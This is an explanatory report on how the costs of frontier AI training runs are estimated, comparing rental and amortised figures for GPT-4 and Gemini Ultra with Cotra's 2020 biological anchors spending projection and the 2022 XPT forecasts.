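# What the largest AI training runs cost from 2023 to 2026, compared with the 2020 biological anchors projection

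## What counts as the cost of a training run

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it performs well on a very large body of data. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and adjusting them takes so much arithmetic that developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A training run is one continuous stretch of this work. The quoted cost of training a model is usually the cost of the final run, which produced the released version.

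The cost of the largest training runs affects who can afford to build leading AI models, and a 2020 forecasting model projected that cost year by year. The projection is hard to check because developers seldom publish what they spend, and outside estimates for the same AI model often differ by a factor of three or more, in large part because the estimators count different things.

### What happens during a run

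Large language models go through two stages of training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model learns to predict the next one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the result as a model that knows a great deal about language but does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

Post-training supplies that behaviour. At many companies it now includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills models learn this way. For Llama 3, Meta's team trained on example answers and on pairs of better and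 worse answers instead, because they found reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale.

How much post-training adds to the cost of a run depends on the method. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that fine-tuning the largest version of Llama 3 on example answers took only about 1% as much computation as pretraining it. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the study gives a split of roughly 80% pretraining and 20% post-training.

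Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Unlike a run's dollar cost, its FLOP count doesn't depend on the type or price of the chips, so researchers can use it to compare runs on different chips and from different years.

Outsiders can estimate the total in two ways. If they know the model's design, they can use a rule of thumb. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more, which gives

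FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token and trains on about 17 trillion tokens needs about 10^26 FLOP. If analysts know the hardware instead, they can multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed and by the length of the run. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Converting FLOP to dollars introduces larger errors.

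### From FLOP to dollars

The research group Epoch AI maintains much of the public data on training runs. Two of its contributors, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this conversion:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU-hour is one AI chip used for one hour. Peak FLOP per second is the chip's speed under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that speed achieved during training. The figure 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

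A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, the NVIDIA chips Meta used to train Llama 3, would cost about $160 million at $2 per GPU-hour. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, it performs about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, so the run would need about 80 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size xAI reached in Memphis in July 2024, would finish it in about 33 days.

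Developers rarely disclose utilisation or price, so estimators have to assume both. The same run costs very different amounts across a plausible range:

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 112 million | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
| 45% | 62 million | $94 million | $125 million | $187 million |

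Two careful people who agree exactly on the FLOP count can thus put the cost anywhere between about $95 million and about $340 million.

Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta measured 38% to 43% while pretraining Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. This is a better guide than most figures because it was measured on a very large run.

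Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because much of the work is generating attempts, which leaves more of each chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests that outsiders can estimate the figure only roughly. If a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest ran at 35%, the run would need about 120 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $240 million instead of $160 million. Applying a pretraining utilisation to all of a recent model's FLOP will therefore probably underestimate its cost.

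Rental prices also change. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by a firm that tracks the chip industry, puts a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, the cost of the example run would have risen from about $136 million to about $189 million in five months for the same work.

A cost estimate also depends on which rental price it uses. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53 in mid-October 2026, well above the $2.74 transaction price. Customers rent most capacity under privately negotiated contracts, and the big AI companies often sign for four or five years at unpublished prices. Denain and Wu's range of $1.50 to $3 is only a guess, though a reasonable one, at what large customers pay.

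The peak speed in the formula depends on number precision, which is how many binary digits (bits) the chip uses for each number. Halving the precision typically doubles the speed. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about 1.98 × 10^15 with 8-bit ones, so training entirely in 8-bit at the same 35% utilisation would bring the cost of the example run to about $80 million. In 2025 Erben and colleagues still described 16-bit as the industry standard, at least among developers who published their methods, and 8-bit as promising.

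NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), but an asterisk marks this as the speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that works only when half of the parameters in each small block are zero. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page explains that the speed without sparsity is half the listed one. A cost estimate that uses the listed speed for an ordinary run will therefore be half the correct figure.

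### Rent, wear, purchase and development

The conversion formula gives a rental cost, which is GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly price of renting the chips. This is the right measure of what an outsider would pay for the same computation on the market. It is also the easiest to work out, because the hourly price already includes electricity and the network between servers, as *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), by a team from Epoch AI and Stanford, notes. But the largest developers mostly own their chips or rent them under private agreements, and so pay less than the public rate.

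For an owner the more natural measure is amortised cost, which is the part of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up, plus energy. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, the full paper behind that summary, calculate it in steps:

1. They take the price of a chip together with its share of the server and the network.
2. They reduce that price for the chip's age when the run begins.
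3. They charge the run for the value that the chip loses while the run lasts.
4. They add the electricity.

Chips lose value at the rate that newer ones improve in computation per dollar. The paper sets this rate at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%, so a one-year-old chip is valued at 72% of its purchase price when the run starts. Energy averages 9% of the total. Rental estimates are on average about twice as high as amortised ones, so two published figures for one model can differ by that much without either being wrong.

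The depreciation rate is an assumption, and market prices have not always matched it. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rate as two or three years before. A chip that still earns its original rent is unlikely to have lost 28% of its value each year. But when Cottier and colleagues lowered the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, their amortised cost estimates fell by only 15% on average.

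The purchase price of the whole cluster is far larger, because it includes the value the chips still hold when the run ends. If each H100 costs $40,000 with its share of servers and network (a figure assumed only for the arithmetic), the 100,000 chips in the example cost $4 billion. A 33-day run on new chips uses up about $118 million of that, not counting electricity. The owner can then use the chips to train the next model or serve customers. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, Cottier and colleagues estimate a purchase price of $800 million and an amortised cost of $40 million. The $800 million indicates how much capital a newcomer must raise before starting, but it is a poor measure of what the run itself consumed.

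Development cost, the broadest of the four, covers everything a company spends to produce a model, including staff, small-scale experiments, failed runs and the final run. It is the relevant figure for what a company must budget to develop a new model from scratch. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of the final run, with a median of 2.2. They base this on thin and somewhat old evidence from GPT-3, two open models from 2022 and Meta's general use of its machines. The estimate excludes staff. In the four projects the team examined closely, pay and company shares for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of the total cost.

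It is also hard to decide which experiments belong to a "project", since an experiment may serve several later models or none. Denain and Wu avoid this problem by looking at whole companies, and find that final runs accounted for about 10% to 23% of what three developers spent on computation for research and development. FLOP counts for individual models normally exclude experiments.

Cottier and colleagues simulated the combined effect of their uncertain inputs to gauge how far off their estimates could be. For GPUs, which are on open sale, the true purchase price should lie between half and twice the estimate. For amortised costs, the range is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. It is wider still for TPUs, because Google designs these chips for itself and does not sell them, so there is no purchase price to start from.

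The team could compare their estimates with actual spending for only two models. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, recorded costs totalling $1.98 million, while the rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, the final run's share of the grant was about $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of under $1 million and the rental estimate of about $2 million. Both methods were therefore within a factor of three of actual spending, at least for runs that cost a small fraction as much as the record-size ones.

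### Converting to 2020 dollars

The projection is in 2020 dollars, so later costs must be adjusted for inflation to be comparable with it. The usual method is to multiply the amount by an official price index's value for 2020 and divide by its value for the year of the spending. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' Consumer Price Index averaged 258.8 in 2020 and 313.7 in 2024. If a developer had paid the example's $160 million in 2024, the cost in 2020 dollars would be 160 × 258.8 ÷ 313.7, or about $132 million. Using another official index, such as the GDP deflator, would change the result by a few per cent, which is small compared with a factor of three.

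It is easy to adjust an estimate for inflation from the year the model came out, even when the estimate is already in another year's dollars. Cottier and colleagues, for example, chart purchase prices in 2023 dollars, so the 2023 index applies to every model on that chart, including those that came out in 2017. It is also easy to adjust by the price of chips instead of by general prices. That would obscure the growth in spending by combining it with the falling cost of computation, and the two need separate accounts.

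## The 2020 projection: one billion dollars for a single run by 2025

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is a draft report on when developers might build transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To help answer this, Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could first afford enough computation to train a transformative model. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, splits this estimate into a requirement and a budget. Cotra used the human brain as a yardstick for the requirement, hence the "biological anchors" of the title. Her central estimates ranged from about 10^28 FLOP, based on the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10^41 FLOP, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. To turn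 the requirement into a date, she also projected how much computation a developer could buy for the largest training run each year, based on how many dollars the developer would spend and how many FLOP each dollar would buy, with an allowance for better algorithms.

Cotra (2022) writes in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* that she did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. OpenAI released GPT-2 three months before she began and GPT-3 a month before she finished, so the projection predates nearly all commercial spending on large language models.

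Leaving algorithms aside, five inputs determine the budget:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion, in 2020 dollars |
| Growth in spending after 2025 | doubles every 2 years |
| Ceiling on spending | 1% of the largest national economy's GDP |
| Price-performance in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar |
| Price of computation after 2025 | halves every 2.5 years |

The 2020 path is the year-by-year spending that follows from these inputs. It starts in 2025 because Cotra expected spending to rise very fast until then and more slowly afterwards. The ceiling of 1% of US GDP has no effect before 2027, since it was already about $233 billion in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. Inflation matters more, because the projected $1 billion is about $1.2 billion at 2024 prices.

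### Where the billion came from

When Cotra was writing, the most expensive published training run was AlphaStar, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning from that figure to $1 billion. She guessed that companies had already trained unreleased or proprietary models two to eight times as large, at a cost of $2 million to $8 million. She wrote that spending on the largest run would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. At that rate, $1 million grows to about $1 billion in five years, since ten doublings multiply a sum by 1,024.

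Cotra considered this rate consistent with the recent growth in spending. An influential 2018 OpenAI analysis had found that the computation used in the largest runs was doubling every three to four months, but later work with more data put the figure at about six. Spending grows more slowly than computation because chips get cheaper. If computation doubles every six months while its price halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles about every seven and a half months.

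A direct measurement of dollar costs gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training machine learning systems grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and July 2022, doubling about every seven months. Five years at that rate would turn AlphaStar's $1 million into about $280 million, and Cotra's guess for unreleased models into $560 million to $2.3 billion. Her $1 billion projection was therefore a fair extrapolation if her guess about unreleased models was right, and an aggressive one otherwise. However, Epoch AI's estimate describes machine learning systems in general, and the most expensive runs may follow a different trend.

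Cotra also argued that companies could afford a $1 billion training run. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Such a run would have used less than 2% of any of these reserves.

It was less clear whether a company would want to spend that much. Cotra thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs costing "a few hundred million dollars" with little to show beyond promising research. This supports a forecast of a few hundred million dollars more directly than one of a billion. Her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million, less than a third of her best guess.

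### The final run alone

The $1 billion is the projected cost of the computation in one final training run. Cotra labels this input to the model as the compute cost of the most expensive training run. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series written at Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative about how the model treats hardware and spending, also treats the figure as the cost of the final run.

Cotra estimated the development cost of a whole project separately, at 10 to 100 times the cost of the final run for projects around 2020. She expected the multiple to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive and developers had more reason to economise on everything else. A developer exactly on the 2020 path would therefore have spent $2 billion to $10 billion on its whole project in 2025. A project costing $1 billion in total would have been well below the path, because its final run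 would have cost only $100 million to $500 million.

Rental cost is the cost measure closest to the one Cotra used. She derived her price of computation from the rental price of a V100, an NVIDIA chip two generations older than the H100, at about $1 an hour. Rental estimates are usually about twice amortised ones, so an amortised estimate of $500 million corresponds to roughly $1 billion in her terms. The match isn't perfect, because her argument about company reserves concerns the money a developer would actually spend, not the public rental price.

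Cotra also forecast when developers would complete runs of a given size, whether or not they published them, and she expected some delay between completion and publication. Public records of released models can therefore show that a developer reached a given level of spending by a certain date, but they can't rule out a larger, unannounced run.

### Growth after 2025

For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated how much money a company could raise if it believed it could train a transformative model, instead of extrapolating trends. Large technology companies typically had a market value close to $1 trillion, about ten times their cash. She thought such a company might be able to borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for the project, or another $100 billion to $500 billion. She concluded that by 2040 an AI company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the whole project, including about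 $100 billion on computation for the final run.

Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years". Doubling exactly every two years would instead reach $181 billion in 2040.

Hadshar, comparing Cotra's inputs with later forecasts, lists Cotra's doubling time as 2.5 years, but the original figure is two years. Cotra derives two years in the report and uses it as her model's default, and Epoch AI gives the same figure. Hadshar also describes a two-year doubling from 2025 to 2040, followed by slower growth as spending nears the ceiling, so the 2.5 may be an attempt to cover both periods with one number. The choice changes the 2026 projection by only 7%, from $1.41 billion with a two-year doubling to $1.32 billion with a 2.5-year doubling.

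The 2025 figure extends a trend, while the growth projected after that is based on how much a company could raise if it had a very strong incentive. This later projection is closer to an upper limit on spending than to a prediction, and it assumes that a developer has already completed a $1 billion run.

### Computation per dollar

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. With the price of computation halving every 2.5 years, this implies 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, close to the 1.3 × 10^17 estimated from AlphaStar's size and cost. The figure already includes her assumption of about one-third utilisation.

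She had little confidence in it. Among all the numbers in the report, she considered her hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", and she had neither interviewed hardware experts nor read the industry's own technical forecasts. In 2022 she raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, 9.5 times the original, for reasons that Hadshar lists:

- The V100 was already on its way out in 2020, and its successor, the A100, delivered two to three times as much computation per dollar.
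- Big companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used.
- Utilisation had risen from about a third to perhaps 50%.

Together, these corrections multiply to a factor of between 6 and 13.5, which accounts for the whole revision. Most of the error lay in the starting point, because every correction except the gain in utilisation concerns chips and prices that existed in 2020 or soon after. At the revised figure, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^26. A comparison with Cotra's 2020 projection has to use the smaller number.

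### Yearly values from 2023 to 2026

The model begins in 2025, so values for 2023 and 2024 must be interpolated from earlier figures. Cotra thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. To get from $80 million at the end of 2021 to $1 billion at the end of 2025, spending has to grow 12.5-fold over four years, or by a factor of 1.88 a year.

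| Year | Largest run, 2020 dollars | FLOP per dollar | Size of run, FLOP | Origin of the dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10^17 | 6.5 × 10^25 | interpolation |
| 2024 | $530 million | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^26 | interpolation |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10^17 | 4.0 × 10^26 | Cotra's input |
| 2026 | $1.41 billion | 5.3 × 10^17 | 7.5 × 10^26 | Cotra's two-year doubling |

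The size of each run is the spending multiplied by the FLOP per dollar. For 2026, that is $1.41 × 10^9 × 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The FLOP per dollar values for 2023 and 2024 are also calculated, by extending the 2.5-year halving in the cost of compute backwards from 2025.

Another way to fill in the early years is to work back from the $1 billion using Cotra's six-month doubling time. This gives much lower values: $250 million and 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 2024, and $63 million and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for 2023. The results differ because her statements don't fit on one smooth curve. If spending had doubled every six months from $80 million at the end of 2021, it would have passed $1 billion before the end of 2023.

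The interpolated values are the better baseline, because they start from a specific sum that Cotra gave for a specific date. But she offered the $80 million as a minimum, so her own expectation for 2023 may have been higher than $280 million. The alternative method gives a 2023 figure less than a quarter of that. For 2024 the two methods differ by only a factor of about two, and for 2025 and 2026 they agree. A 2023 run is therefore a much weaker test of the projection than one in 2025 or 2026.

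In the projection, the size of the largest run grows by a factor of about 1.87 a year after 2025, which is 1.41 from higher spending times 1.32 from cheaper computation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, reports an analysis that found Cotra's overall growth rate too low once better algorithms are included.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

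Two years after Cotra's report, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a far lower answer to a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects and 80 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was how much money would be spent on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

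The superforecasters' median answer for the end of 2024 was $35 million, though only 31 or 32 of the 80 answered the question. Those who did also gave a high figure, which they saw as having a 5% chance of being too low. The median high figure was $70 million, and the equivalent low figure was $10 million. A typical superforecaster therefore saw about a 1 in 20 chance of a run costing more than $70 million by the end of 2024. Hadshar calls $70 million the "most aggressive" case, but it is the median of the high figures, not the highest one given.

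Neither number applies to the experts, whose forecasts on the inputs to Cotra's model tended to be closer to hers by about a factor of ten. Between 14 and 21 experts answered each relevant question, and only five or six of them specialised in AI.

The superforecasters' median for 2024 is about one-fifteenth of the $530 million on the interpolated path. Hadshar calculates that their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, so the largest run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. Even in the aggressive case, where spending doubles every 6.7 years, the first $1 billion run would arrive around 2050, about 25 years later than on the 2020 path.

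In their written explanations, most of the forecasters' teams reached these low numbers by applying a modest multiplier to the cost of known runs. One team observed that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another estimated that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, whereas continuing the trend in OpenAI's 2018 analysis would have required a run costing $200 million to $1.5 billion by 2021. Teams also pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and to DeepMind research suggesting that developers would run short of text before they could make good use of much larger models. Participants with high forecasts reasoned more like Cotra, from company budgets and the value AI might create.

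The low forecasts were reasonable on the public evidence of 2022, when no known run had cost close to the $80 million that Cotra had expected by the end of 2021. Cotra herself wrote in her 2022 update that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" after technology shares fell.

Unreleased models may explain part of the gap. Cotra expected the most expensive run at any time to be for a model that its developer had not released. The tournament's rules also counted such runs, but the forecasters didn't mention them in their explanations. If these runs cost two to eight times as much as public ones, as Cotra guessed, the $35 million becomes $70 million to $280 million. The top of that range is close to her conservative forecast of $300 million for 2025, but far below her best guess.

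Replacing Cotra's inputs for spending, hardware prices and algorithms with the superforecasters' medians moves her model's median year for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. Of the inputs that Hadshar could replace, the growth rate of spending after 2025 made the biggest difference.

Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run as of 2023 was above the $35 million that the superforecasters had expected by the end of 2024, but less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Cotra had projected for 2025.

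## 2023: GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

That estimate of about $40 million is for GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. In December, Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. Neither company has published the cost of its training run or enough detail to calculate it directly.

Most later comparisons cite three sets of figures for these models. Cottier and colleagues put the amortised cost of the final run at $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives rental costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The first two sets of estimates differ on which model cost more, although largely the same people produced both.

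### What the companies disclosed

When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's researchers described their methods only in general terms. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was withholding the model's size, the exact training data and the number of chips. Google said it trained Gemini Ultra on TPU v4 chips but did not say how many it used.

Altman made his remark at an MIT event in April 2023. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that someone asked whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, a number already in circulation, and Altman answered that it had cost more, without elaborating. This is the only first-hand figure for either model, but Meyer (2024) fairly calls it vague. It gives only a lower bound, and Altman could have meant the cost of the final run or of the whole project.

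### GPT-4's chip-hours come from a leak

In July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, a SemiAnalysis report, that they had gathered details of GPT-4 from many sources. Longport (2023), a brokerage platform, republished the main training figures. According to these figures, OpenAI used about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on around 25,000 A100s (the NVIDIA chip before the H100) for 90 to 100 days, with utilisation of at least 32%, and one run cost $63 million.

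These numbers are consistent with each other. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 57 million GPU-hours. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the cluster would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed, and 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP implies a utilisation of 34%. The $63 million is about $1.10 per GPU-hour. However, the leakers or the analysts may have calculated some of the numbers from the others, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are correct.

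SemiAnalysis later put the number of A100s at about 20,000, with the same FLOP and number of days. That would require 42% utilisation, which is high but possible for 2022, and would lower the GPU-hours and any cost calculated from them by a fifth.

GPT-4's total parameter count doesn't help much in estimating its training computation. Meyer cites reports of 1 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, but Patel and Wong describe GPT-4 as a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Putting the full count into the formula 6 × parameters × tokens would therefore overstate the computation.

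### Renting the same chips

Cottier and Rahman of Epoch AI led the AI Index's work on training costs. They started with 138 large models and found enough information to estimate the cost of 48. For each one, they multiplied the chip-hours by what a cloud company charged for that chip around the time of training, using archived price lists from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Cottier and colleagues used the discounted cloud price for a customer who commits to three years, although no training run lasts that long. They asked cloud companies for quotes and found that large customers can negotiate well below the list price, so they judged the three-year rate closest to what a developer would actually pay. For OpenAI, they used Microsoft's prices because the two companies are partners.

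This method gives $78,352,034 for GPT-4, though the estimate is meaningful only to the nearest million dollars. Dividing it by 57 million GPU-hours implies a price of about $1.37 per GPU-hour, so the AI Index and the leak differ mainly in price. *Report on Frontier Model Training*, an independent analysis, estimates about $60 million, again for a customer willing to rent for much longer than the training run.

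Three rental estimates fall between $60 million and $78 million, but they are not independent checks on how much hardware OpenAI used, and all three assume a long-term discount. At $1.75 per GPU-hour, the same run would have cost $100 million, so Altman's remark could be true of the final run alone if OpenAI's computing was somewhat more expensive than the AI Index assumed.

The date used for the price is also slightly odd. The rule subtracts the training time and two more months from the model's publication date. For GPT-4 that gives October 2022, even though OpenAI finished training in August. Cottier and colleagues say the exact date made little difference because they had few prices and those were stable.

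### How the amortised figure arises

The published inputs are detailed enough to reconstruct the $40 million, at least approximately:

1. An A100 cost about $15,000 in 2020. Its share of the server raises that to $24,900. The network between servers makes up 19% of the total, so the full price is about $30,700 per chip.
2. The A100 came out in May 2020, and Cottier and colleagues allow 90 days for delivery. When the run began, in about May 2022, the chips were therefore some 21 months old. At the study's depreciation rate each had kept 57% of its value, or $17,500.
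3. The chips then lost value at a rate of about 32% a year, which comes to 64 cents per chip-hour. Over 57 million hours that is $37 million.
4. Electricity adds about $3 million, if each chip with its share of the server is rated at 0.8 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The total is $40 million. At the price in step 1, 25,000 new A100s would cost about $770 million, which is also close to the study's $800 million for buying the cluster. Both matches suggest that the team used the leak's original figure of 25,000 chips, not the later 20,000.

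### Gemini Ultra ran on chips that Google does not sell

Training Gemini Ultra would have cost an estimated $191.4 million at cloud rental prices. Google Cloud charged $1.45 per chip-hour for a TPU v4 on a three-year commitment, and at that price $191.4 million buys exactly 132 million chip-hours. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a training time of around 100 days, which would require 55,000 chips. The round numbers suggest that these were the estimators' inputs.

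The figures for Gemini Ultra are harder to check than GPT-4's. Epoch AI prefers to calculate a model's training operations from its design and data, because estimates from hardware usually need more assumptions. But Google published neither Gemini Ultra's size nor the amount of data. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists the run at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A TPU v4 has about 28% of an H100's peak speed, so completing that many operations in 132 million chip-hours would require a utilisation of 38%, which is plausible. But some estimates from 2024 were as high as 9 × 10^25 FLOP. At the same utilisation, a run of that size would have taken 80% more chip-hours and cost about $345 million to rent.

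The amortised figure needs a value for the chip itself, which Cottier and colleagues bracketed from two sides:

- For a low estimate, they began with what it costs to manufacture an H100 system, $8,665 per chip. They scaled this down for the TPU's lower speed and up for its earlier date, then took out the server. The result is about $2,200. It leaves out Google's design costs, its smaller production volume and the cost of working with the chip company Broadcom.
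- For a high estimate, they asked what an NVIDIA chip of the same performance would have sold for in 2021, and got about $12,100. That price includes NVIDIA's profit, which Google doesn't pay.

They then took the geometric mean, $5,176. This is a reasonable way to choose a value from a wide range, but the data don't show that the true price is near the middle. Adding the server and network brings the price to about $10,500. The chips were a little over two years old when training began and had lost about half their value, so the run used up about 20 cents of each chip's value per hour.

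In the table below, the published results are the rental costs and the last row. The other figures are reconstructions from the inputs.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 A100s | 55,000 TPU v4s |
| Duration | 95 days | 100 days |
| Chip-hours | 57 million | 132 million |
| Rental price per chip-hour | $1.37 | $1.45 |
| Rental cost | $78 million | $191 million |
| Price per new chip, with server and network | $30,700 | $10,500 |
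| Loss of value per chip-hour | $0.64 | $0.20 |
| Loss of value over the run | $37 million | $26 million |
| Electricity | $3 million | $3 million |
| Published amortised cost | $40 million | $30 million |

### Why the ranking changes

Gemini Ultra used 2.3 times as many chip-hours as GPT-4. Its TPUs rented for nearly the same price as GPT-4's A100s, so its rental cost was higher by almost the same factor. But a TPU lost less than a third as much value per hour as an A100, so Gemini Ultra's total depreciation was lower despite the extra hours.

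Cottier and colleagues attribute the low figure to the age of the TPUs and to the markup Google avoids by making its own chips. The markup appears to matter far more in the reconstruction. OpenAI's A100s had also lost 43% of their value before training began, so depreciation accounts for only about a tenth of the gap in hourly cost. Nearly all the rest arises because a new TPU cost about a third as much as a new A100.

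Google probably spent closer to $30 million on hardware and power, though it also gave up the chance to rent those chips to customers. The rental cost tracks the size of the run better, since Gemini Ultra took about 2.4 times as many FLOP as GPT-4 and the chips for it would have cost 2.4 times as much to rent. In 2020 dollars, Gemini Ultra's rental cost is about $163 million, below the $280 million that the 2020 projection gives for 2023.

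### How far off the estimates could be

Applying the study's 90% ranges gives an amortised cost of $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, so the two estimates overlap almost completely.

The main unknown in GPT-4's cost is the number of chip-hours, which the team says it can estimate only to within a factor of three for a typical model. That range may be wider than necessary for GPT-4. If the leak is right about everything except the number of chips, the run took between 43 million and 60 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $59 million to $82 million to rent at the AI Index's price. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how reliable the leak is, and an error in it would make most published costs for GPT-4 wrong too.

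The largest unknown for Gemini Ultra is what a TPU costs Google, which the study estimates only to within a factor of four. Using the high estimate of $12,100 per TPU instead of the geometric mean would raise the amortised cost to about $63 million, well above GPT-4's, while the low estimate would reduce it to about $14 million. GPT-4 therefore ranks as the more expensive run on this measure mainly because the study uses the geometric mean.

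The rental figures avoid this problem because Google published its rental price. The number of chip-hours is still uncertain, and an error of a factor of three in either direction would put Gemini Ultra's rental cost between $64 million and $574 million.

### The trend and the billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues meant these two estimates mainly as points on a longer trend. From Epoch AI's database of 796 notable models, they took the 276 that appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training computation. They kept the 45 models that were among the ten largest at release and that they could price. They collected 142 rental and purchase prices for 24 kinds of chip to price them.

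Amortised training costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), based on a log-linear fit. At that rate, costs double about every nine months. Individual models scatter widely around the trend, which explains 61% of the variation.

The growth rate is more certain than any single cost, because an error that affects all models alike, such as a wrong depreciation rate, raises or lowers all the costs without changing their growth rate much. Rental prices give a similar rate of 2.6 times a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.2. But when the team left out models trained on TPUs, 23 models remained and the rate rose to 2.9, a statistically significant difference.

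The study's best-known result extends this trend to project runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. An increase from $40 million to $1 billion is 25-fold, which takes 3.7 years at 2.4 times a year. Counting from GPT-4's release, costs would reach $1 billion in late 2026, or between early 2026 and late 2027 across the growth rate's confidence interval.

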